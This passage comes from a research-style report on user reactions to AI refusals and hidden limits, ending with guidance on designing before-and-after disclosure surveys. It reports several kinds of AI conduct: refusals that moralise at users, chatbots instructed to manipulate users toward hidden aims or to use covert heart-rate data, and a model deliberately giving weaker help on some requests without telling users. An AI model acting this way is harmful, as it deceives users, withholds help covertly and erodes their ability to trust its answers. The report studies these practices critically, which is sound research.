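- a referral that suited their circumstances, since a suggestion to take a walk can hurt somebody with a disability
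- some form of support or follow-up after the refusal.

Most of these are forms of help, and several would make a refusal less likely or less abrupt. A reason can't replace them. One user told Tang and colleagues that he had come to see his assistant as a machine trying to be safe, but still felt that nobody could help him.

Refusals from current models seldom include the kind of reason these users asked for. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 language models and classified the refusals. Of these, 70% described the request as unethical, harmful or illegal, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the company's rules, and 1% cited the model's inability to help. Even among refusals of requests about suicide and self-harm, about 40% described the request as wrong.

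The tone of refusals has also become firmer. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic apologised in more than 90% of their refusals in early 2024, but in between 0% and 4% by early 2026. Li and colleagues did not measure how users reacted. Moral disapproval may suit a request for help with a violent crime, but it is more likely to do harm when the model has misunderstood an innocent person.

A gently worded reason can still be misleading. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees liked that the companion app Replika responds to sensitive subjects by saying it is "still learning how to talk about this topic". This puts the fault on the system. But if the maker deliberately put the subject off limits, it also hides the purpose of the limit, and users who later find that out may object. The same interviewee preferred blunt refusals to gentle changes of subject because she could tell when she was being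 refused.

### How much of the improvement comes from the reason?

In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, a flat refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points compared with a full answer. Giving a reason reduced that loss by 22%, and partial compliance reduced it by 59%. A similar calculation for Nahar and colleagues' experiment, with the group that saw no refusals as the baseline, gives a reduction from giving a reason of about 32% when refusals were rare and 8% when they were frequent. These figures are rough because the two experiments used different scales and different kinds of refusal. They suggest that a reason offsets perhaps a fifth to a third of the loss from an occasional refusal, and less when refusals are common.

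The effect of tone is harder to quantify. The interviews provide good evidence that blame hurts people who are already distressed, but neither experiment varied the tone of a refusal while keeping its reason the same. Some of the apparent benefit of giving a reason could come from the reply being longer and more polite.

The help that partial compliance gave may not explain all of its advantage. Unlike a flat refusal, it provided some information and did not include an open refusal. Redirection also offered help, but with an open refusal, and it recovered only 21% of the lost satisfaction, about as much as giving a reason did. People may care much more about information on the subject they asked about than on a related one. Or they may have been happier with partial compliance largely because they didn't notice the limit.

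An experiment could separate these explanations by giving people the same partial answer with an added line stating what it leaves out and why. If satisfaction stayed near 4.1, most of the partial answer's advantage would have come from the help it gave, but if satisfaction fell towards 2.8, the score for an explained refusal, most of it would have come from hiding the limit.

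## How do people react on learning that a limit or motive was hidden from them?

When people learn that an AI assistant had a hidden motive, they think worse of its advice, but their plans and opinions seem to change less. In public disputes over hidden limits, some critics have objected mainly to the concealment and said they could accept a visible limit.

Most of the experiments concern hidden motives, such as a chatbot's aim of steering people towards risky investments. Users who learn of such a motive have good reason to distrust what they have read. A hidden limit on the length or subject of answers only withholds something, so people may react less strongly to it. The evidence on limits comes mainly from public cases, where nobody measured what users wanted before they found out.

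### Rating the same advice twice

In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people in Britain and the United States asked a chatbot for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In four of the experiment's six versions, the chatbot had a hidden incentive, which was either harmful, such as making the user dependent on the chatbot, or meant to benefit people. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they believed a related statement, before and after the conversation. A harmful incentive roughly doubled the odds that they moved towards the harmful belief.

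The researchers then revealed the incentive and asked participants how strongly they agreed that it was morally wrong. Participants couldn't judge the incentive before they knew about it, so this question has no "before" answer to compare with.

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) adapted the same chatbot and asked questions that people could answer both times. All 488 participants lived in the United States and talked to a chatbot with a harmful aim. Of these, 238 used an interface called DISARM, which gave warnings during the conversation. After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM announced that the chatbot could be manipulative. It also labelled the replies that used manipulative tactics, and users could click on a reply to see the tactic and the hidden incentive behind it. The other 250 people saw an ordinary chat window.

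After the conversation, all participants rated the advice from 1 to 7. The researchers then told them that the chatbot had followed instructions to manipulate them and explained its hidden aim. All participants then rated the same advice again.

| Rating of the advice | No warnings: before and after the reveal | Change | Warnings: before and after the reveal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.91, 3.93 | −0.98 | 3.76, 3.15 | −0.61 |
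| Well-rounded | 4.54, 3.66 | −0.88 | 3.20, 2.73 | −0.47 |
| Biased | 4.30, 5.28 | +0.98 | 5.55, 5.85 | +0.30 |
| Helpful | 4.74, 4.09 | −0.66 | 3.70, 3.29 | −0.41 |
| "I plan to act on at least some of this advice" | 4.24, 3.63 | −0.61 | 3.23, 2.81 | −0.42 |

(Smith and colleagues calculated the changes before rounding.)

Among people who had seen no warnings, the reveal lowered the accuracy rating and raised the bias rating by about a point each. Their plans to use the advice changed less, from slightly above the middle of the scale to slightly below it. Answers varied a lot, so many people must still have planned to act on some of the advice. That may be reasonable, since a chatbot with a bad aim can still make some sensible suggestions.

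The timing of the disclosure seems to have mattered. Even before the full reveal, people who had seen warnings during the conversation rated the advice worse on all five questions than the others did after it. The warnings pointed to specific phrases in the chatbot's replies, which may be more convincing than a general statement at the end. People without warnings had also just rated the advice fairly well, and may have been reluctant to contradict themselves. But the two groups were not judging identical advice, since the chatbot had instructions to back off when a user resisted, and the warnings probably changed the conversations too.

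People who saw the warnings seldom confronted the chatbot about its motives. Of their 1,927 messages, 28.4% disputed the content of the advice and only 4.6% challenged the chatbot's intent. Another 40.5% showed no resistance, but this figure seems to include messages sent before the first warning, which would be roughly three in every eight. Participants had to send at least seven messages, so the study could not record whether they would have preferred to end the conversation.

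The study also doesn't show whether people change their minds back after the reveal. Participants' beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without warnings and 3.3 points with them, but the researchers measured both shifts before the reveal and did not measure beliefs again afterwards. Participants could have decided that the advice was biased and still kept the opinions they had formed from it.

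Smith and colleagues had no control group that answered the questions twice without being told about the manipulation, though random changes in people's answers are unlikely to explain these shifts in the averages. A more serious problem is that the researchers told participants the chatbot was manipulative just before asking them again whether its advice was biased, so participants could easily have guessed the expected answer.

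The reveal disclosed the harmful aim and the concealment together, so the aim alone might account for the whole drop. The beneficial incentives that Shen and colleagues used would make a useful comparison. If people rated advice lower after learning that its hidden aim had been to help them, that would be better evidence that they dislike concealment itself.

### Less trust in other AI systems

Participants in Smith and colleagues' experiment also lost some trust in AI assistants in general, which they rated before the conversation and again after the reveal. Agreement that assistants are honest about what they are trying to do fell from 5.03 to 4.52 among people without warnings, and from 4.83 to 4.26 among those with warnings. Both groups also became less comfortable acting on an assistant's advice without checking it.

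The pattern differed for one question, which asked whether AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind. Agreement fell from 4.61 to 4.18 among people who were given warnings but hardly changed among those who weren't (4.60 to 4.54). People who read about manipulation while it was happening may have drawn a broader conclusion from it than people who heard about it at the end.

These changes include any effect of the conversation itself, because the first ratings came before it. They still suggest that one company's hidden limit could make users more suspicious of another company's products. A researcher who reveals a hidden limit and then asks about other AI systems may get more negative answers than if she had asked before revealing it.

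### A chatbot that used people's heart rates

In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), participants learned about a hidden practice halfway through the experiment. The 24 participants wore virtual-reality headsets that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against one of their opinions. In two of these, the chatbot received the measurements and instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone.

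During the first two conversations, participants did not know that the chatbot could use their heart rate and pupil size. It received these measurements in one conversation but not the other, and participants rated it more persuasive when it had them (3.75 out of 7, against 2.33). The experimenter then said that the chatbot would now read these measurements. In the last two conversations, this difference shrank to 0.33 points.

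Wei and colleagues estimate that ratings of persuasiveness also fell overall, by 1.57 points at the announcement, after allowing for any gradual trend across the session. But they found no sign that the announcement changed how far people's opinions moved. Over the whole study, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and 12 of 46 without them. Learning about the measurements may have made people describe the chatbot as less persuasive without making them harder to persuade.

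With only 24 people, the study could have missed a moderate change in how easily they were persuaded. The announcement also always came in the middle of the session, so the drop may have happened because people had grown tired of arguing or had already discussed their most interesting topics. The drop was sudden, which suggests that the announcement caused it, but Wei and colleagues rightly avoid treating this as proof.

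The experimenter said that the chatbot would read the measurements from then on, not that it had already done so. Participants learned about the earlier deception only after giving all their ratings. The drop may therefore show how people react to being monitored, rather than to learning that they had been monitored in secret. To test the second reaction, researchers could tell a random half of the participants that the monitoring had begun with the first conversation.

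Knowing about the monitoring did not make it easy to recognise. One participant said of the chat, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". Users who read a general notice about an AI system's limits may also find it hard to tell whether those limits affect a particular answer.

### Anger at a filtered news feed

People's first reactions to a hidden filter may not last. The best-known evidence is from an older technology, Facebook's news feed, which uses software to choose which posts each person sees. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *Reasoning about invisible algorithms in news feeds*, interviewed 40 Facebook users and found that 25 of them did not know the filter existed. (Motahhare Eslami is also one of the authors of the DISARM study.)

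The researchers showed participants their usual feed beside an unfiltered one. Those who had not known that software was leaving posts out were surprised and angry at first. Participants were most upset about missing posts from close friends and family. Some had wrongly assumed that these friends were choosing not to share things with them.

By the end of the study, most participants were satisfied with what the filter had chosen. When the researchers contacted them again two to six months later, most were about as satisfied with their feeds as they had been before they learned about the filter. They also used Facebook more actively and felt more in control of it.

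Comparing the two feeds probably helped, because participants could see that the unfiltered one contained many posts they did not want. Someone who learns that her AI assistant shortens its answers usually has no longer version to compare them with, and may think she has missed more than she has. An interviewer could show her both versions before asking which she prefers.

Participants could also have liked Facebook's choice of posts and still thought that the company should have told them about it. And 40 people who agreed to spend time discussing their news feeds are not representative of Facebook's users. Even so, a study that recorded only first reactions would have found anger and missed that most participants were fairly content months later. A study of hidden AI limits needs to measure reactions at both times.

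### ChatGPT's switch to another model

In September 2025, some ChatGPT users noticed that replies changed style partway through a conversation. Many of them had chosen GPT-4o, a model they liked for its warmth. When they wrote about emotional or personal matters, a different model sometimes answered, without any notice in the conversation.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT at OpenAI, then explained that the company was testing a safety system that sent messages on sensitive and emotional topics to a model meant to handle them with more care. The switch was temporary and applied to one message at a time, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. OpenAI had announced such a plan in a blog post on September 2, but users who had missed it learned of the system from their own conversations.

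Some users still objected after learning the reason, complaining that OpenAI was treating adults like children or that they had paid for one model and were getting another. A notice of the switch would not fully answer either complaint, because both concern the switch itself, though it would have helped users who only wanted to know which model they were talking to.

As in the example of the short answers, users first experienced the behaviour and then learned its purpose. But before the explanation, nobody had asked a sample of them what they wanted, so it's impossible to say how many it persuaded. Users who found it convincing had little reason to post about the subject again.

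### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a 319-page system card describing the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Some of the limits it described were visible to users. If a user asked about certain subjects in cybersecurity or biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user received a notice.

Another limit applied to requests for help with developing frontier language models, the most advanced kind. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original system card as saying that this limit would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

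The policy was therefore public, and anyone who read the relevant passage knew that Fable 5 might give weaker help with some requests. But nobody could tell whether it had done so in a particular answer.

AI researchers, developers and policy experts began protesting within hours, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Anthropic soon apologised and said it would make the limit visible. By June 11, it had revised its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) to describe the new arrangement. In the company's apps, an Opus model now answers these requests too, and users receive a notice. By default, programmers who connect their own software to Fable 5 receive a refusal with a reason.

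The original system card stated the purpose, so the critics cannot have been angry simply because nobody had told them. Anthropic wrote that it worried about speeding up AI development in general, and in particular about helping other developers build powerful systems without adequate safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe these risks were. Some critics may have seen only the shorter extracts that circulated online. But Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on openly available models, quoted the explanation at length in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* and still objected strongly.

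People can know a stated purpose without believing it. Lambert thought the limit had far more to do with protecting Anthropic's competitive position than with safety. Goldman quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, who wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety as an excuse for monopolistic behaviour. Rereading the explanation would not have helped people who suspected this. Ball's remark also applied to other AI companies, much as Smith and colleagues' participants lost some trust in AI assistants in general.

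### Objections to the limit and to the concealment

Some critics could accept limits as long as they could see them. Lambert wrote that the visible filters for cybersecurity and biology could be frustrating, but that Anthropic was entitled to use them and was being consistent. He then asked "why isn't there a classifier to downgrade AI research requests?" (A classifier here is a program that detects requests on restricted subjects.) Anthropic introduced more or less this two days later. Lambert welcomed the change and said it dealt with a key concern but did not fully restore the trust the company had lost.

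In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons, even if some were commercial, for not wanting others to develop frontier models with Fable 5. But he called the original, hidden version of the limit a serious mistake.

The concealment also drew a practical objection. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026), the post from which Willison took his title, explains the problem for a small software company. Ready trains small AI models for his travel app. If Claude gave him bad advice about one of them, he could not tell whether Claude had made a mistake, his problem had no solution, or the hidden limit had taken effect. He also could not tell where Anthropic drew the line between frontier research and ordinary product development.

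A visible notice largely solves the first of these problems. A developer who knows that he has reached a limit can use another tool or ask a colleague, whereas one who doesn't know may waste days on bad advice. Concealment can also harm developers to whom the limit never applies, because even a small chance that it did could make them doubt every wrong answer. A notice doesn't settle where the limit should be, however.

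Other critics wanted the limit removed. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), Willison called the new visibility good news but said it would be much better if Anthropic dropped these refusals entirely. Two others raised objections that telling users about the limit does not address. Goldman reports that Jeremy Howard, the head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which he thought increased the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, argued that concentrating such abilities slows scientific progress.

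Lambert, Willison and Howard might all have answered no on June 9 if asked only "Do you approve of this limit?", but they wanted different things. A survey could distinguish these critics by asking separately about the limit with a notice, the limit without one, and no limit.

### Why Anthropic hid the limit

Willison's second post also reproduces Anthropic's reason for hiding the safeguard. People can test a visible safeguard for weak points, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. The company said a hidden safeguard could target requests more narrowly, so Anthropic could release Fable 5 quickly and interfere with very few harmless requests. Anthropic later called this the wrong trade-off.

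Making the limit visible had a drawback. An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives, meaning harmless requests that the safeguard catches by mistake. The revised system card likewise says that the company put robustness and broad coverage first so it could launch sooner, and would work on precision later.

Anthropic replaced a narrow, hidden limit with a visible one that probably caught more harmless requests. Users who triggered it now got an answer from an older model instead of a deliberately weakened answer from the new one. These changes make the case less useful as a natural experiment. If a critic was happier after June 11, it may have been because the limit was now visible, or because she preferred the older model's answer to a weakened one.

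Users might reasonably disagree about which version is better. Someone who asks about AI development once a year may prefer the narrow limit because it is less likely to interfere with her work, while someone who relies on Fable 5 every day may accept more interruptions in return for knowing when they happen. Nobody was asked to make this choice in the protest. Critics demanded a visible limit without an estimate of how many more harmless requests it would catch, and Anthropic's statements did not include one.

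The number of people affected does not seem to explain where critics directed their anger. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, which Lambert quotes, fewer than 5% of sessions visibly switched to the older model. The hidden limit affected 0.03% of traffic. Sessions and traffic are different units, but the visible limits very likely affected much more use. Critics complained about the visible limits too, but the company reversed its policy over the hidden one.

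Concealment is one explanation for the difference. Another is that the hidden limit concerned the critics' own profession. Biologists also had reasons to dislike the visible limits, but they may have had fewer followers among people who discuss AI online.

### Why the protest is poor evidence about most users

The people who protested about Fable 5 had read a long technical document, or followed others who had, and many of them worked on AI. Their objections may have been entirely right, but they were not a representative sample of users, so the protest cannot show how many users shared those objections.

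People with strong complaints are also more likely to speak. In an invented example, 5% of a million users dislike a limit, and one in 50 of them posts about it, which makes 1,000 posts. Among the other 950,000, one in 5,000 posts in the company's defence, which makes 190. Critics write 84% of the posts, although they are 5% of the users. If half the users disliked the limit and people posted at the same rates, critics would write 99%. A reader would see overwhelming opposition in both cases.

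Silence is no easier to interpret, because a user who said nothing about Fable 5 may have approved of the limit, never heard of it, not cared, or stopped using the product. Goldman mentions that two well-known commentators, Ethan Mollick and Andrej Karpathy, praised the model without joining the protest against the hidden limit. Karpathy had recently joined Anthropic, and their praise doesn't show what either man thought of the concealment.

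People who encounter a hidden limit usually don't know it. Critics of Fable 5 could object to the policy, but they could not report from experience how much worse its answers were. ChatGPT users could at least notice a change of style. In both cases, affected users who noticed nothing could not complain, and unaffected users could blame the limit for an ordinary mistake.

Someone who wants a company to change its policy also has good reason to sound as angry as possible in public and little reason to mention that she would accept a compromise. Some of Fable 5's critics worked on competing or openly available models, so they had a professional interest in the outcome as well as a principle to defend. Their public statements may differ from what they would have told an interviewer in private.

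Finally, the protest lasted only about two days. That was long enough to record a first reaction, but Facebook users' first reactions were a poor guide to how satisfied they felt months later. Because Anthropic gave in so quickly, nobody can find out whether anger about Fable 5 would have faded in the same way or grown as more developers began to wonder about their own wrong answers.

The protest is much better evidence of why people object than of how many do. Protesters complained about unexplained wrong answers, unclear boundaries, unequal access and doubtful motives, which a researcher might not have thought to include in a questionnaire. To find out how common each complaint is, she would have to ask a random sample of users, including those who had never heard of the limit.

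## How should a survey measure preferences before and after disclosure?

The most informative survey design is to ask everyone the same question twice, tell a randomly chosen group the reason in between, and compare how much each group's answers change. It also includes a question about why people think the AI behaves as it does, because someone who has already guessed the reason learns nothing from the disclosure.

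This is a form of *information experiment*, in which researchers give randomly chosen respondents a piece of information and compare their answers with those of the others. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2023) reviews how economists have used the method to study subjects from tax to health. The method is useful when researchers can't change a fact but can change what people know about it. For example, they can correct people's estimates of the number of immigrants in a country. Similarly, a researcher studying an AI system usually can't change the reason its maker limits the length of answers, but can decide which participants learn it.

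### The steps of an information experiment

In the running example, participants would first use the assistant for a few tasks with its length limit in place. They would then say how they feel about answers of that length and how much electricity they think shorter answers save.

Next, the researcher tells a randomly chosen part of the sample about the limit and its purpose. Haaland and colleagues recommend a short, neutral text. They also suggest a chart that puts each person's estimate beside the true figure, which makes the information easier to take in.

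Everyone then answers the questions about beliefs and preferences again. The people who received no information serve as the re-asked control group.

Finally, the researcher contacts everyone again, usually one to eight weeks later, because effects often fade in that time. In one experiment that Haaland and colleagues describe, people read an expert forecast of the chance of a recession and immediately moved their own estimates about 32% of the way towards it. Two weeks later, the shift had shrunk to 13%.

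A follow-up can also show whether knowing the reason makes the next short answers less irritating. However, the people most annoyed by the disclosure may stop using the assistant or ignore the follow-up survey, which would make their group look more satisfied than it is. The researcher should therefore compare how many people return from each group.

### Why beliefs need measuring too

Suppose the limit cuts the assistant's electricity use by 30%. One user had guessed 5% and another 60%. When they learn the true figure, the first has a reason to like short answers more, and the second to like them less. If the sample contains equal numbers of both, the average preference may not change, even though the information mattered to everyone. Haaland and colleagues give the example of telling people where they stand in the income distribution, which raises some people's estimates and lowers others'.

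Participants who have already guessed the reason lower the average effect of disclosure. If 40% of participants already knew that the limit saves energy, and the disclosure raises the other 60%'s ratings by a third of a point, the average for the whole sample rises by only a fifth of a point. A company that repeated the survey after the news had spread would find an even smaller effect, even if nobody cared less about energy.

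Asking about beliefs again after the disclosure helps explain why a preference did not change. Someone whose estimate moves from 5% to 30% but still wants longer answers has accepted the fact and decided it doesn't outweigh her reasons. If her estimate stays at 5%, she may have skipped the text or disbelieved it, and a clearer explanation might still affect her preference.

People often change their beliefs without changing their preferences. In one study that Haaland and colleagues cite, accurate figures on American incomes raised by 12 percentage points the share of people who thought inequality had increased, but hardly changed their views on policy. If the researchers had asked only about policy, they could have concluded that participants had ignored the figures.

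To measure how much people learn, economists compare the change in someone's estimate with the gap between her first estimate and the true figure. A user who first guessed 10%, was told 30% and now says 20% has covered half of the gap. But some people in the control group will also get closer to the truth, because they think harder the second time or correct a typing mistake. Haaland and colleagues allow for this with the equation

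U = β₀ + β₁(T × G) + β₂T + β₃G

U is the change in a person's estimate and G is the gap. T is 1 for people who received the information and 0 for the control group. β₃ is the share of the gap that people close without the information, and β₁ is the extra share that the informed group closes, known as the *learning rate*. β₀ and β₂ allow for changes that don't depend on the gap. If the informed group closes half of the gap and the control group closes a tenth, the learning rate is 0.4.

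Learning the reason may also change people's beliefs about other things. In one experiment, people who read about inflation changed their expectations of economic growth. Users who learn that an assistant saves energy may infer that it is a weaker model or that its maker is short of money. The second questionnaire should therefore ask about quality and trust as well as electricity.

### Three ways to compare before and after

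The simplest design is to survey one sample of users before the company announces a limit and a different sample afterwards. Nobody has to answer twice, but anything else that happens between the two surveys can affect the result. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic restored Claude Code's higher effort setting nine days before it added the 100-word limit. If one sample had been surveyed at the start of that month and the other after the limit was added, either change could have caused a difference in their answers.

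If the researcher surveys both samples at the same time and chooses at random who reads about the limit, she can reliably measure the average effect of reading about it. She still can't tell which people changed their minds, because she has only one answer from each.

Asking the same people before and after the disclosure, as in the Generative Energy Arena, shows who changed their preferences but not why. This matters most in surveys of people who have complained.

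A re-asked control group solves this problem too. The effect of the disclosure is the average change in the informed group minus the average change in the control group:

Effect = (I₂ − I₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

I₁ and I₂ are the informed group's average answers before and after the disclosure, and C₁ and C₂ are the control group's. In the invented figures below, users who had complained about short answers rate keeping answers at that length from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly in favour).

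| | First answer | Second answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed group | 2.8 | 3.9 | +1.1 |
| Control group | 2.8 | 3.2 | +0.4 |
| Effect of the disclosure | | | +0.7 |

Without the control group, the researcher would have reported an effect of 1.1 points, more than half as large again as the real one.

The calculation works only if the survey assigns people to groups at random. People who choose to read a company's explanation probably differ from those who don't, and their opinions might have changed differently even if they hadn't read it.

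Some survey experiments save money by showing everyone both versions of a question, in random order. This works badly for disclosure, since a person who has learned why an assistant gives short answers can't forget it before answering as an uninformed user. Liu and Zhang (2026) work out the resulting error in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*. If the first version affects the second answer by a different amount in each order, the combined estimate is wrong by half of that difference, no matter how many people take part.

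Researchers often run a statistical test for such carryover effects, but it can easily miss them. Using data from one well-known experiment, Liu and Zhang calculate that a carryover difference would have to be 1.7 times as large as the effect of the question wording to be equally easy to detect. The problem mostly disappears when everyone first answers the same question without any information, because any carryover should then be similar in every group.

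### Does asking twice distort the result?

The first question could still change how people react to the disclosure. Somebody who has just said she dislikes short answers may not want to contradict herself, which would make the disclosure's effect look smaller, or she may see the second question as an invitation to change her mind. McDonald and Hanmer (2023), in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*, tested these predictions in two experiments, and the results favoured the second prediction.

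Larger comparisons have found that asking twice changes the estimated effect little or reduces it modestly. In *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) ran six studies and concluded that asking twice tends to give the same results as asking once, but with much greater precision. Many political scientists began asking twice as a result.

Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler then repeated four of the six experiments and added two others in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (2025), with 13,163 Americans in three separate samples. Asking twice reduced the measured effects by 20% on average, with an uncertainty range of about 12% to 29%. It also roughly halved the standard error, a measure of how much an estimate would vary by chance between samples.

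Jordan and colleagues had nearly ten times as much data as the original study, so their finding of a small reduction is the better guide. In one of the three samples, however, asking twice increased the effect of an opioid clinic's distance on people's support for it by 77%. A 20% reduction is therefore a reasonable allowance for a new survey, but not a precise correction.

People may want to be consistent without remembering what they said. In the three experiments that compared separate groups, 30% of second answers differed from the first. When asked, people were unaware of half of these changes and thought another 11% were in the opposite direction.

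The effects shrank by 54% among people who correctly said whether they had changed, and by only 2% among the rest. This suggests that people stick to their first answer when they remember it, but Jordan and colleagues are cautious about that explanation because the information affected how accurately people reported their changes.

The *Solomon four-group design*, which the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed in 1949, tests directly whether asking the first question distorts the effect of the information. Researchers randomly choose both who answers the first question and who receives the information.

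| Group | First question | Information | Final question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | Yes |
| C | No | Yes | Yes |
| D | No | No | Yes |

The difference between groups A and B in the final answers is the effect of the information on people who have already answered once. The difference between C and D is its effect on people who haven't. If the two differences are about equal, asking the question beforehand didn't change the effect of the information.

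One of Jordan and colleagues' experiments had this structure and resembled a disclosure. Some people learned that foreign aid makes up about 1% of the American federal budget, and everybody then rated their support for spending on it, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In a random sample of the population, the information raised support by 0.089 among people who answered once and by 0.065 among those who answered twice, about a quarter less. In two samples of volunteers, the reductions were 39% and 12%, but only the 39% reduction was statistically significant.

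If asking twice shrinks an effect from 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread around the average) to 0.16, a Solomon design needs about 15,000 people in each of its four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A single company could rarely afford a study that large. The design is more useful for ruling out a severe problem, such as a first question that eliminates the effect.

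Putting more questions between the first answer and the second does not seem to help. Jordan and colleagues varied the distance and found that it hardly mattered, though effects were, if anything, slightly smaller when the questions were further apart. *Survey item placement has little effect on data quality or treatment-effect estimates* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on five surveys with 15,159 people in all. A ten-minute survey can therefore ask about short answers both before and after the disclosure.

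Whether asking people twice gives a more accurate estimate than asking once depends on the size of the survey. Suppose the true effect is 0.2 standard deviations, first and second answers have a correlation of 0.7, and asking twice shrinks the measured effect by 20%. With 200 people per group, the typical error is about 0.10 standard deviations if they answer once and 0.08 if they answer twice. With 2,000 per group, it is about 0.03 for one answer and 0.05 for two, because a larger sample reduces random error but not the 20% shrinkage. The two methods are equally accurate at about 600 people per group.

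The later version of the replication, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, still recommends asking twice in many practical cases. Asking the same people before and after disclosure is also the only way to count how many changed their minds in each direction. A large survey could get the benefits of both methods by putting the first question to only a random half of its participants.

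### A survey about short answers

The survey needs at least four groups to separate the effects of the limit, its purpose and its concealment, with each group reading one more fact than the last. All participants use an assistant that limits its answers to 100 words. They then answer the first questions and read one of these texts.

| Group | Text |
|---|---|
| Control | A note of similar length on another subject, such as how to save a conversation |
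| Limit | "This assistant limits its answers to 100 words." |
| Purpose | The same, plus "The company set the limit to reduce electricity use." |
| Concealment | The same as the Purpose group, plus "The company did not tell users about the limit while they were using the assistant." |

Comparing each group with the one before it isolates the effect of the added sentence. The table illustrates this with invented results on the same 1-to-7 scale.

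| Comparison | Message it isolates | Average changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit minus Control | The limit exists | −0.3 and +0.1 | −0.4 |
| Purpose minus Limit | The limit saves electricity | +0.3 and −0.3 | +0.6 |
| Concealment minus Purpose | The company kept it quiet | −0.1 and +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Concealment minus Control | All three together | −0.1 and +0.1 | −0.2 |

The reason raised acceptance by 0.6 points, but the other two messages more than cancelled this out, leaving acceptance 0.2 points lower in the Concealment group than in the Control group. Researchers who surveyed only those two groups would see the drop and might conclude that the reason had failed to persuade anyone. The company could get most of the benefit by announcing the limit and its purpose from the start.

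This design measures how learning the purpose affects people who have just heard about the limit, and how learning of the concealment affects people who already know the purpose. Someone who learned of the concealment first might react more strongly to it and then be less willing to believe the stated purpose.

The comparison for concealment may also understate how much people mind the concealment. People in the Limit and Purpose groups have just used the assistant without any notice, so many will realise that nobody told them about the limit. The extra sentence only draws attention to concealment they have already experienced.

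To test concealment itself, the researcher could tell some participants about the limit and its purpose before they use the assistant and tell others only afterwards. Both groups would end up with the same information, but only the second would have used the assistant without it. The comparison would also include any effect that knowing the reason had on how much people enjoyed the answers as they read them, so it should supplement the four groups rather than replace them.

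A fifth group should hear an empty reason, such as "This assistant limits its answers to 100 words because its answers have a maximum length." Comparing this group with the Limit group shows whether any sentence that sounds like a reason makes people more accepting, as it did when people asked for small favours at the copying machine. Comparing it with the Purpose group shows how much the energy saving itself matters.

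All the texts must be true. A researcher who builds her own assistant should actually limit its answers and measure the electricity this saves. If a company set the limit partly to cut costs, a text that mentions only electricity is misleading, and some participants will suspect this. Haaland and colleagues advise giving the control group no information if the alternative is to deceive people. Participants in every group should learn the full facts, but only after the follow-up, because the control group can't serve as a comparison once it has been told.

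### Wording the questions

"Now that you know short answers save energy, are you happy to keep them?" is a poor question. It repeats the reason, suggests that the reason ought to matter, and names only one of the possible answers. It also makes no sense to people in the control group, so their answers can't be used for comparison.

The main question should have the same words before and after the disclosure and should not mention the limit. It should also name a kind of request, since people may want brief answers to some questions and long answers to others. The survey could use questions like these:

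| What it measures | When to ask | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Before and after | "For questions like the ones you asked today, would you be for or against this assistant continuing to give answers of about this length?" (seven points from "strongly against" to "strongly in favour", or "no view") |
| Choice between two options | Before and after | "For such questions, which would you choose: longer answers, or answers of about this length?" |
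| Guess at the purpose | Before | "Why do you think this assistant's answers are the length they are? If you have no idea, please say so." |
| Belief about energy | Before and after | "If the assistant's answers were half as long, how much would its electricity use change, if at all?" (a percentage, up or down) |
| Belief in the stated reason | End, only for people who read it | "How likely is it that saving electricity was the company's main reason?" (0 to 100%) |
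| View of the notice | Very end | "Which would you prefer: a limit with a notice, a limit without a notice, or no limit?" |

The question about the purpose is open-ended because a list of options that included "to save energy" would suggest that purpose to everyone. Haaland and colleagues note that open questions show what comes to mind without prompting, and that numerical answers are easier to compare than phrases such as "a lot". A familiar reference point, such as the electricity needed to charge a phone, can make these numerical answers less erratic.

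The question about electricity also reminds people of energy, including those in the control group. This helps show what the information adds, since the reminder alone can't explain a difference between the groups. But a notice in a real product would both inform users and remind them. A company that wants to predict the effect of its notice could ask only a random half of the sample the electricity question before the disclosure, and see whether the notice has a larger effect on the other half, who hadn't been reminded of energy.

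The preference question should come before any mention of electricity, so that the first answer reflects what people want without a reminder. The question about notices has to come last because the control group would learn from it that there may be a limit. For the same reason, anyone who will take part in the follow-up should not be asked it until the follow-up.

### How many people to ask

Larger groups make it easier to distinguish a real effect from chance. The usual target is 80% *power*, meaning that a study has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant result if the effect is as large as expected. When people answer once, each group needs this many people:

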